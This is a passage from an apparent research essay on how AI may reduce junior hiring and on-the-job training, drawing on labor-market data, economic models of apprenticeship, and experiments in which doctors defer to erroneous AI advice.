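Robotic surgery is a well-documented case of a technology that took away the junior's part in the work. In *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2019) compared how residents, the doctors training to be surgeons, learned traditional open surgery and robotic surgery. He watched 94 operations, totaling 478 hours, at five hospitals, then interviewed senior surgeons and residents at 13 other teaching hospitals (Beane, *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills*, 2022).

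In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands. A resident may begin by holding tissue out of the way and gradually take over more of the operation, and Beane found that residents learned well this way. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console and so can do most of the operation alone. Beane said that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice", according to UC Santa Barbara, where he taught.

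In The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, Beane wrote that only a minority of residents found an effective alternative way to learn. They used what he called "shadow learning", which meant specializing in robotic surgery earlier than they were supposed to, rehearsing away from patients, and struggling through parts of operations with little supervision. Early specialization takes time from a resident's general training, and unsupervised practice may put patients at risk, so a hospital could hardly make these methods its official program.

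Beane's evidence comes from observation and interviews. Senior surgeons decided which of the residents he interviewed were high performers, so the study does not measure how much worse the others operated. Residents lost practice because the senior surgeon no longer needed their help once there was a robot. The robot was not an AI system and made no decisions, but AI agents could have the same effect in an office. A senior programmer who used to hand small tasks to a junior to save time can now hand them to an agent.

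### Young workers on the payroll

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, rated by how much a language model could help with or take over each occupation's tasks.

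Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave 15%. About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their positions. Experienced workers in the exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

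The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. Departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as those from other jobs. The declines in young people's employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out whole tasks, according to a classification of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work did not show this pattern.

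Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken the case that it did. In one comparison, young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18% relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced the estimate to 9%, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8%. They point out that AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for college graduates removes part of the effect they are looking for. That is plausible, but it means the payroll data cannot be used to separate the effect of AI from other troubles in the graduate job market.

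Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. By November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs. They then fell about another 18 points, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

ADP's clients are not typical American employers. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in ADP's payroll data. But for professional, information and financial services, the two sources gave similar gaps of 21 and 23 points. Those sectors include most law, accounting and software firms, so the payroll data may be a better guide to the supply of future experts than to the whole economy.

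### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure ratings estimate what AI could do in an occupation, but a firm may not use it there. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked instead at which firms were adopting it. They combined LinkedIn résumés from about 65 million American workers with nearly 200 million job advertisements. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These firms made up under 4% of the firms in the data but had 16% of the jobs.

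From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. Over the next six quarters, it fell about 9% at the adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment kept growing. As in the payroll data, the cause was slower hiring. Fewer juniors left the adopting firms, and slightly more were promoted. The decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

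The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If so, part of the decline reflects managers' forecasts, and hiring could recover if those forecasts prove wrong.

Adopters are also unusual firms. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and about half are in information or professional services. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole firm equally but not of a change that hurt only the juniors.

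### Remote work as the cause

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring that other economists attribute to AI. Beginners are harder to supervise at a distance and may learn more slowly, so a firm whose staff work from home has reason to prefer experienced people.

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. Rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and janitors near the bottom. When they analysed each measure separately, scoring two standard deviations higher on either one predicted a fall of about 5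 percentage points in the junior share of an occupation's new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that offered remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar firms that did not. They do not rule out large effects of AI, and their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

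The timing gives them some support. David Deming, a Harvard economist, said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger's averages for all firms also show junior and senior employment diverging from mid-2022, although the difference between adopters and other firms appears only in 2023.

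Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by adding Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, which reduced the relative fall only from 18% to 15%. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home. But those jobs are mostly clerical, such as bank teller and receptionist, so this is weak evidence about the professions. The two teams may disagree because Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted people on payrolls by age, while Lambert and Schindler classified new hires by seniority from online profiles. AI exposure and remote work overlap so much that the way researchers measure each one can affect which appears to matter.

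If remote work, rather than AI, explains the decline in junior hiring, the supply of experts may still suffer. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues in which software engineers who worked near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback, with the largest gains for younger and newer engineers. Juniors who are hired to work remotely may therefore learn less. Lambert and Schindler are more optimistic about this explanation because they think managers can learn to supervise people at a distance, whereas AI would call for more drastic policies.

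### Other evidence that AI has changed little

Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers' use of AI to government employment records. According to Lambert and Schindler's summary, they found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that AI had not yet disrupted the working lives of people who used it, but weaker evidence about beginners, because someone who wasn't hired has no job in which to use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Lodefalk and colleagues found a small effect in Sweden, where employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers.

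The Budget Lab at Yale, which monitors the American labor market for effects of AI, has found no widespread job losses in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite and agree with this finding. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of their sample, so even a large change in employment among them barely affects the total.

Unemployment figures also give little sign that AI is to blame. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years both for young college graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. It concludes that AI is probably not the cause of the weak job market. A general slowdown seems likely to explain part of the weakness. But unemployment is a poor measure of how many people are training to become experts, because a graduate who wanted to be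 a programmer and now manages a shop counts as employed.

Some of the decline may be older than generative AI. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) rated thousands of job tasks by whether they involve producing something or judging whether it is right. White-collar occupations that consist mostly of producing have grown more slowly than others in every period since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022. He found no evidence of a change in employment among people of entry age, though his survey data did not record hiring.

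It seems fairly likely that American firms have cut junior hiring in professional jobs relative to other jobs, and that AI caused part of the cut, though nobody has yet measured that part well.

### What hired juniors now do

A firm could hire as many juniors as before and still stop training them, if AI did the tasks they used to learn from. Hosseini and Lichtinger have some of the only large-scale evidence on this. They used a language model to match each of 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms to tasks on a standard list, then compared the tasks listed before and after ChatGPT's release.

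The tasks most exposed to AI became less common in junior job advertisements at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms. The difference between the most and least exposed tasks was about 15 to 17 points, on a scale close to percentage change. Senior advertisements showed no such fall. The estimate for juniors alone narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the tasks in an advertisement may differ from the work the person ends up doing.

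Hosseini and Lichtinger also checked whether juniors were getting more advanced work in exchange. If AI makes beginners more capable, firms might give them tasks that used to belong to seniors. They found no sign of this in the advertisements. These data therefore don't support the hope that AI takes the tedious work and leaves juniors with the instructive part, though such a change might take longer to appear.

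Employers' accounts are consistent with a modest change so far. The National Association of Colleges and Employers reports in *The impact of AI on the early career labor market* that just over a quarter of the employers it surveyed in spring 2026 said AI had reduced the need for tasks that entry-level workers performed. Slightly more than half had discussed using AI this way.

AI can also provide some of the help that senior colleagues used to give. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large study of customer-support staff in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity much more than experienced workers', perhaps by passing on the best staff's methods. But the Turkish students also performed better while they had AI, so higher output does not show that novices are learning to work or supervise alone.

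### Software, law and accounting

The evidence is best for software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found falling employment among young software developers, although their overall result hardly changes when they leave out computer occupations. Crane and Soto, whose work Hosseini and Lichtinger summarize, estimate that employment growth for programmers of all ages has been about 3 percentage points lower since ChatGPT, after allowing for changes in their industries. Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite experiments in which less experienced developers, who have the most to learn from writing code, adopted AI more readily and gained more productivity from it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with an AI assistant learned less about a new library, so juniors who are hired could still miss some of the training, but nobody has measured this over a first job.

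The payroll study is almost uninformative about law. American lawyers usually finish law school at about 25 or later, so most new ones are too old for the study's youngest group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list lawyers among the remote-friendly jobs with relatively low exposure to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger mention reviewing legal documents as a typical junior task that AI could take over, but they do not report separately on law firms. It is still unknown whether new lawyers now read fewer documents themselves.

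Accounting is only slightly better studied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count bookkeeping and auditing clerks among the AI-exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, the group in which young employment has grown more slowly. But clerks are not trainee accountants, and researchers who reviewed early-career work in finance warn against treating the payroll result as a forecast for accounting. Firms that get drafts and basic analysis faster may shrink their junior teams, or may keep them and do more or deeper work. If the teams stay, a trainee might see more cases, but would learn from them only if she still had to form her own view of each.

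### What employment counts leave out

The number of senior people today depends on how many beginners firms hired years ago. Gan therefore predicts that, if people learn to judge work by doing it, a fall in junior hiring will reduce the supply of evaluators only years later, when the beginners who weren't hired would have become senior. He notes that nobody has tested this prediction.

A rough calculation shows how long the delay could be. Suppose training takes ten years, one senior in 30 leaves the profession each year, and hiring of beginners fell permanently by a fifth in 2023. The number of seniors would not change until 2033, but it would be about 6% lower in 2043 and 10% lower in 2053. An employer that looked only at its senior staff would see no problem for a decade, and by then it would take another decade to train replacements.

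This assumes that the people firms did not hire were as likely to become experts as those they did. Many juniors leave a profession early, and the loss would be smaller if firms had mainly turned away people who would have left. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell most among graduates of middle-ranked universities and least among those from the most and least selective ones, but a university's prestige is a poor predictor of who would have stayed and become good at the work. Some of the missing juniors may also be learning at small new companies, which are scarce in the ADP data.

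Employment counts also don't measure how much each junior learns. The residents in Beane's study had jobs at good hospitals throughout their training, so an employment survey would have counted them all, including the majority who got too little practice on the robot.

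## Why might employers train too few experts?

Employers can see that hiring fewer juniors today may leave them short of seniors in ten or twenty years. They may cut training anyway, because a firm that trains a beginner cannot make her stay once she is an expert. Economists have built several models of how this happens and how AI could make it worse. Most of the models that include AI date from 2025 or 2026, and there is little evidence yet on which is right.

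### The trained worker who leaves

The economist Gary Becker described the standard problem in the 1960s. Suppose a bank spends $200,000 teaching an analyst skills that any bank could use. A rival that spent nothing on her training can hire her away with a slightly higher salary, so the first bank has little reason to pay for the training. Becker thought the worker would pay for it herself by accepting a lower wage while she learned, since she would benefit from it.

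Many beginners can't afford to pay for their own training. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) studies a novice who has no savings. The novice can't use knowledge as security for a loan, because a lender couldn't repossess it. A promise to repay the employer later is worth little, because the novice is free to leave.

Firms have avoided losing money on training by having beginners do useful work while they learn. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. The fees more than cover her salary, so the firm can recover the cost of training her before she leaves.

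*Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) models an apprentice who works inefficiently hard for low or no wages in exchange for training. She can do two kinds of task, one that draws on her growing knowledge and one that doesn't. AI could end an apprentice's training by taking over work that teaches her nothing, such as formatting slides, because her employer trains her in exchange for that work.

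### When the apprenticeship bargain survives

In Garicano and Rayo's model, one expert trains one novice in installments, because he would leave without paying if she taught him everything at once. He hands over everything he produces during training and stays because he expects to learn more. To keep him, she has to make his knowledge grow in value at his discount rate, the yearly return that makes him willing to wait for money. Training ends when she has nothing left to teach.

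The first installment of training has to be free because the novice has nothing to pay with. A larger installment makes the novice more productive immediately but leaves less to learn, so the novice stays for less time. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, showed that the expert earns the most by making this installment just large enough for the novice to produce about 37% of a trained person's output (1/e, where e ≈ 2.718).

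A simplified calculation shows how the discount rate affects the length of training. If a trained person produces H a year, the discount rate is r and training lasts T years, the novice's work is worth H × T × e^(−rT) to the expert at the start of training. This value is largest when T = 1/r, so training lasts five years at a discount rate of 20% and ten years at 10%. Rayo told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that a novice who could learn everything in a year or two might take ten.

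Garicano and Rayo (2025) added AI to this model in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI does the simple tasks, so a novice is of no use to the firm until he can do better than the AI alone. The firm has to teach him that much for free, which leaves it less training to sell him. But AI may also make trained experts more productive, which would make the remaining training more valuable.

The outcome depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", the value a trained person produces with AI divided by what AI produces alone. (In another version, Garicano and Rayo divide by the output of a novice who can only just outperform the AI, which should give nearly the same number.) If the ratio is above e, taking on a novice is at least as profitable as before AI. The length of training doesn't change, because the free first lessons would have taken the novice past the AI anyway. Below e, training gets shorter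 and may stop altogether.

The table applies the simplified version to a law firm with a discount rate of 20%, using invented dollar amounts. When the ratio is below e, training lasts (1/r) × ln(ratio) years.

| | AI alone, per year | Trained lawyer, per year | Ratio | Length of training | Value of trainee's work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | none | $300,000 | none | 5 years | $552,000 |
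| AI does simple tasks | $60,000 | $300,000 | 5 | 5 years | $552,000 |
| AI does half the work | $150,000 | $300,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $520,000 |
| AI does most of the work | $240,000 | $300,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $268,000 |
| The same, and AI helps the expert | $240,000 | $480,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $832,000 |
| The same, and AI helps the expert more | $240,000 | $700,000 | 2.9 | 5 years | $1,288,000 |

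A ratio slightly below 2.7 does little harm. When AI does half of the trained lawyer's work, a trainee is worth only 6% less to the firm. The harm is greater when AI comes close to matching the expert and the firm also has fixed costs. In the fourth row, the firm would stop hiring trainees if recruiting and supervising each one cost $300,000.

In the lecture slides *AI and the Future of Talent*, Garicano (2025) calls apprenticeships safe "only if" the ratio is above e. That seems too strong, because in the fifth row the ratio is 2 and the firm still earns more from a trainee than it did before AI. Training always pays when the ratio is above e, but it can also pay when the ratio is lower.

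The last column includes everything the trainee produces. A firm that could get the AI's part of that output without the trainee would count only the rest, and would stop training sooner.

The 2013 model also puts no limit on how fast a novice can learn. On that assumption, a 13-month apprenticeship can produce as good a lawyer as a five-year one, and AI has only removed wasteful delay. If Bainbridge was right that this kind of knowledge develops only through use, the firm would have to release a half-trained lawyer or pay for the remaining years itself. I think the assumption about learning speed matters more for oversight than the exact threshold does.

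### Learning from worse teachers

A beginner can find a job and still learn less if she works for a less skilled expert. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide 2025, revised June 2026) models an economy in which people are novices for one period and experts for the next. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Machines do some of the routine tasks and novices do the rest. The best experts have more applicants than positions even at a wage of zero, while the least skilled can't profitably hire anyone. Skill rises from one generation to the next because only the better experts teach, and each of them teaches several people.

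When machines take over more routine tasks, each top expert needs fewer novices. Output rises immediately, because the machines are more productive and the freed novices go to work for less skilled experts, who can then start producing. But those novices learn less and later become worse teachers, so growth can slow even if no entry-level jobs disappear.

The size of the slowdown depends on how many novices each expert trains and how unequal experts are. Suppose one expert in eight is at least twice as skilled as the weakest, one in 27 is at least three times as skilled, and so on. If each active expert trains four novices, only the best quarter of experts teach, and skill rises by 59% per generation, or about 1.55% a year if a generation is 30 years. If automation reduces the number of novices to three, the best third teach, and growth falls to about 1.23% a year. After two generations,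 skill would be about 17% lower than it would have been. These inputs are illustrative, and the loss would be smaller if exceptional experts were rarer.

Ide's result depends on the assumption that working beside an expert is enough to learn everything she knows. His basic model also treats every routine task as equally useful for learning, though he relaxes this later. But he notes that if automation saves experts enough supervision time, they can run more projects and take on more novices in total, which would raise growth. He thinks early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of novice positions better, but there are only anecdotes about where displaced juniors went, such as reports of graduates joining smaller firms.

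### Knowledge that nobody is paid to produce

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what a whole community knows. In the model, a good decision takes both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. An investor, for example, needs to understand how bonds and shares work, but also how much risk she can tolerate and when she will need the money. If she works out the decision herself, she learns about both, and some of what she learns adds to the community's general knowledge. Nobody pays her for that contribution, so even without AI people make less effort than would be best for everyone.

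AI agents give advice about the particular case, so each person can sensibly put less effort into learning and still decide well. But the community's general knowledge then gets fewer contributions and deteriorates, which makes learning less worthwhile, so people put in even less effort. If people cut their effort sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a drastic remedy, a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Collapse is also less likely when people share their knowledge more widely.

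Some evidence supports the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that people ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, because they use AI instead.

The complete collapse is harder to believe. As *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes, it happens only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has identical cohorts, with no overlap between generations and no differences in what people want. Real professions have older members who teach and a few enthusiasts who would study the subject anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that some general knowledge survives if AI systems can generate part of it. AI therefore seems more likely to reduce a profession's knowledge than to eliminate it.

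### Keeping a skill in case the AI fails

An employer that loses money when its AI fails has its own reason to preserve its workers' skill. Gan and Gan describe two models of this from 2026. Singh and colleagues study a firm that gives up some current output to keep its workers engaged, because engagement builds the skill they need when the AI fails. They distinguish the AI's capability from its reliability. When the AI is more capable, the firm gives up more output by having people do the work, but when it is less reliable, human skill is more useful.

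Bauer considers markets for expert services, where clients find it hard to judge who is competent. Professionals can signal their competence by preserving a fallback skill and being liable for mistakes, so the skill might bring in clients even if the AI rarely fails.

Firms and professionals have these incentives only to the extent that they bear the losses from a failure, and a firm that preserves its workers' skills can still lose those workers to a rival. In both models, the skill matters only when the AI fails. But Gan and Gan also consider a case where expertise helps while an automated checker is working, and in that case a better checker can weaken the human reserve.

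### If AI can do the expert's work too

The models differ in whose work AI replaces, so they give different answers about what happens when it matches the experts.

| Model | What AI replaces | What people are still needed for | If AI matches experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | Novices' simple work | Expert work, which AI may make more valuable | The ratio falls toward 1 and training shrinks to nothing |
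| Ide | Some of novices' routine tasks | Expert skill and the remaining routine tasks | The model doesn't apply, because it assumes that only people have expert skill |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Everyone's effort on their own cases | Adding to general knowledge | Collapse becomes more likely, unless AI can produce general knowledge as well as people do |
| Singh and colleagues; Bauer | Work that people could do, as long as the AI functions | Taking over when it fails | Skill is worth keeping while AI can still fail and someone pays for the failures |

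Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, adds that AI's effect on workers depends largely on whether it can act alone. If it can, and computing power is almost free, expert-level AI could leave people with nothing to contribute. If a person still has to act on its advice, everyone with the AI produces about the same, and pay converges.

This second outcome is a problem for laws that require a person to approve an AI's decisions. Such a law would keep people in the job but would not give the firm a reason to train them well, because a novice with the AI would produce as much as an expert. The firm would have that reason only if it lost money when a novice missed an error.

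For example, suppose an AI produces $900,000 of work a year but makes a $6 million mistake about once in ten years unless an expert catches it. On average, the AI is worth $300,000 a year alone and $900,000 with an expert. If the firm pays for the mistakes, the ratio of these values is 3, which is high enough to make training profitable. If its clients pay for them, the firm gets $900,000 either way, so the ratio is 1 and the firm has no reason to train anyone. Making firms liable for mistakes could therefore increase the supply of overseers more than requiring someone to sign off on the AI's work.

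### Cheaper training and higher pay

One reply to these models is that the old apprenticeship is no loss, since it was slow partly because masters made money from its length. Schools, simulators or AI tutors might teach the same skills in less time. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial, apparently of the Harvard physics tutor, in which students needed less time than in an active-learning class, though the researchers tested them right after the lessons.

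Moving training out of the firm would also avoid the poaching problem, because students can often borrow for a degree, or the public can pay for it. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo suggests that universities teach general principles well enough for graduates to be worth more than AI when they start work. But that standard keeps rising. In the law firm above, a graduate would need to do half of a trained lawyer's work in the third row and 80% in the fourth. It is also unclear whether a course can supply the variety of cases that juniors used to see.

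A shortage of senior experts would probably raise their pay and make more people want to become one, but those people may be unable to pay for the training. In Ide's model, automation makes expertise more valuable, and novices would gladly pay for a place with the best experts. They don't get one because they have no money, can't borrow and can't accept a wage below zero. Higher pay helps more in Garicano and Rayo's model, where training becomes more profitable as experts become more valuable. Even there, it wouldn't produce new experts in time for firms that are already short, and those firms may prefer to hire from rivals. Garicano notes that technology companies have bid around $100 million for senior AI researchers while AI eliminates entry-level jobs.

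Firms could instead share the cost of training through an industry-wide fund, or require trainees to accept lower pay for some years afterwards. Governments could also subsidize training. According to Garicano, Singapore's SkillsFuture program refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training in judgment. A subsidy would help if firms were cutting training because it was no longer profitable. It would help much less if juniors had jobs but were learning from the wrong people, unless the subsidy depended on who taught them.

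### Data that could tell the models apart

A fall in junior hiring doesn't show which of these models is right, and Lambert and Schindler's findings on remote work show that it may not be due to AI. Firms' stated plans don't help much either. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter presented hypothetical cases to recruiters at over 2,800 Swiss firms. The recruiters planned fewer training positions the more tasks they expected to automate and the sooner they expected to automate them. This is evidence that automation discourages training, which most of these economists would expect.

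To test Garicano and Rayo's model, researchers would need to measure what AI produces alone in each occupation and what a trained person produces with it. If the model is right, training will get shorter in occupations where a trained person with AI produces less than about 2.7 times as much as AI alone, and stay the same length where they produce more. Firms already know how long juniors take to become seniors, so valuing the output would be harder than measuring training time.

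Testing Ide's model requires records of who works for whom. If he is right, juniors will move from the most productive firms and supervisors to less productive ones, even in occupations where total junior employment holds steady, and those who moved will be less productive ten years later. Payroll records that identify the employer could show now whether juniors are moving.

For Acemoglu and colleagues, the important quantity is how much people reduce their own effort as AI advice improves. Researchers could measure this in fields with public records of people's contributions, such as answers on programming sites or published medical case reports. If contributions level off after an initial fall, a collapse is unlikely.

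If the models of fallback skill are right, firms will preserve more practice without AI where their AI tools fail more often or where they are liable for mistakes. Researchers could test this by comparing hospitals or law firms under different liability rules, provided those employers recorded how much work their staff still did without AI.

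## Does it take an expert to catch an AI's mistakes?

A shortage of experts weakens oversight only if experts catch AI errors that other people miss. In most experiments that give people wrong AI advice, experts do. Experienced doctors reject bad advice more often than beginners, but they still accept a lot of it, sometimes after reaching the right answer on their own. Training more experts would help, but would not by itself make oversight reliable.

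### Wrong advice on medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. Radiologists place each mammogram in a category on a standard scale, BI-RADS, according to how suspicious it looks. The suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but it was wrong for 12 of the next 40.

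| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored almost the same, so a hospital with a good AI system might see no difference between its beginners and its experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as the beginners but still misread more than half of those mammograms.

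Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how each group would have scored without one. Part of the gap between the columns comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. Sánchez also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. A real product could have a larger or smaller effect. Readers might trust it more if it made fewer mistakes, as Bainbridge's argument about reliable automation implies.

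An AI's false alarms did not sway very experienced readers in one small 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in blood vessels, on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group apparently had only three readers, so the last result may reflect those three people more than experts in general. False alarms are also fairly easy to check because the AI shows the reader where to look, which it doesn't do for an aneurysm it has missed.

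In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched from a correct judgment to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and from a wrong judgment to a right one in only 29. The 7% isn't comparable with Dratsch's figure, because the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists defer to the AI more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

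### Doctors who didn't know and doctors who gave in

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to separate AI errors that doctors missed for lack of knowledge from those they accepted out of deference. The researchers built CORA, a language-model system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six doctors, 20 of them with at least ten years of post-residency experience, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone first, then saw CORA's answer and citations and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

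The table rearranges the study's counts according to who was right at first.

| CORA's answer | Doctor's first answer | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the doctors still reached the right answer in 31 of them. In 44 of the 61 errors that got through, the doctor had not known the answer, and in the other 17 the doctor had known it but gave it up. Lack of knowledge was the more common problem, which supports the worry about the supply of experts. No doctor who started with a wrong answer reached the right one when CORA was wrong too. That is partly a result of the design, since the researchers told participants not to consult books or colleagues, while a doctor with doubts in a clinic could order a test.

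The 17 who gave in had written down their own correct answer a moment earlier. Most gave in when they thought a citation supported CORA's answer. Doctors kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases when they saw such support, and in 23 of 25 when they did not. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so other sources of confusion in the questions might explain part of the difference. Still, a citation cannot truly support a wrong answer. The doctors had mistaken passages about the right disease or drug for proof, and avoiding that mistake probably takes considerable knowledge.

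Someone can also recognize a problem correctly but still defer to an AI about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents in breast imaging saw wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. A test of their ability to read images would not have revealed this deference.

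Experts are least protected against an AI's mistakes outside their own field. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more to AI when its answer is harder to check. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a misleading answer about a rare blood disease usually did no better or did worse on their second attempt, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help. The confidence intervals are very wide, so the study is evidence only about the direction of the effect.

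### Teaching people to resist

Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts also show automation bias, following an automatic aid's incorrect advice and missing problems it fails to flag. The review found that neither training nor instructions had prevented this.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 points lower than the others after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained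 them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 20-hour course did not eliminate the loss. The trial cannot show whether the course reduced it, because every doctor had taken the course.

A warning about a particular answer may work better than general advice to be skeptical. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it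 is unclear which one helped. The rating was the average of ratings from three other language models, an early example of AI assisting the overseer. It would miss an error if the other models made the same mistake.

### When the overseer makes things worse

Oversight also often fails to improve on what the AI would do alone. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so doctors who had accepted every answer would have scored about five points higher than the 82.6% they achieved. They corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers but were wrong in 67 cases where it was right.

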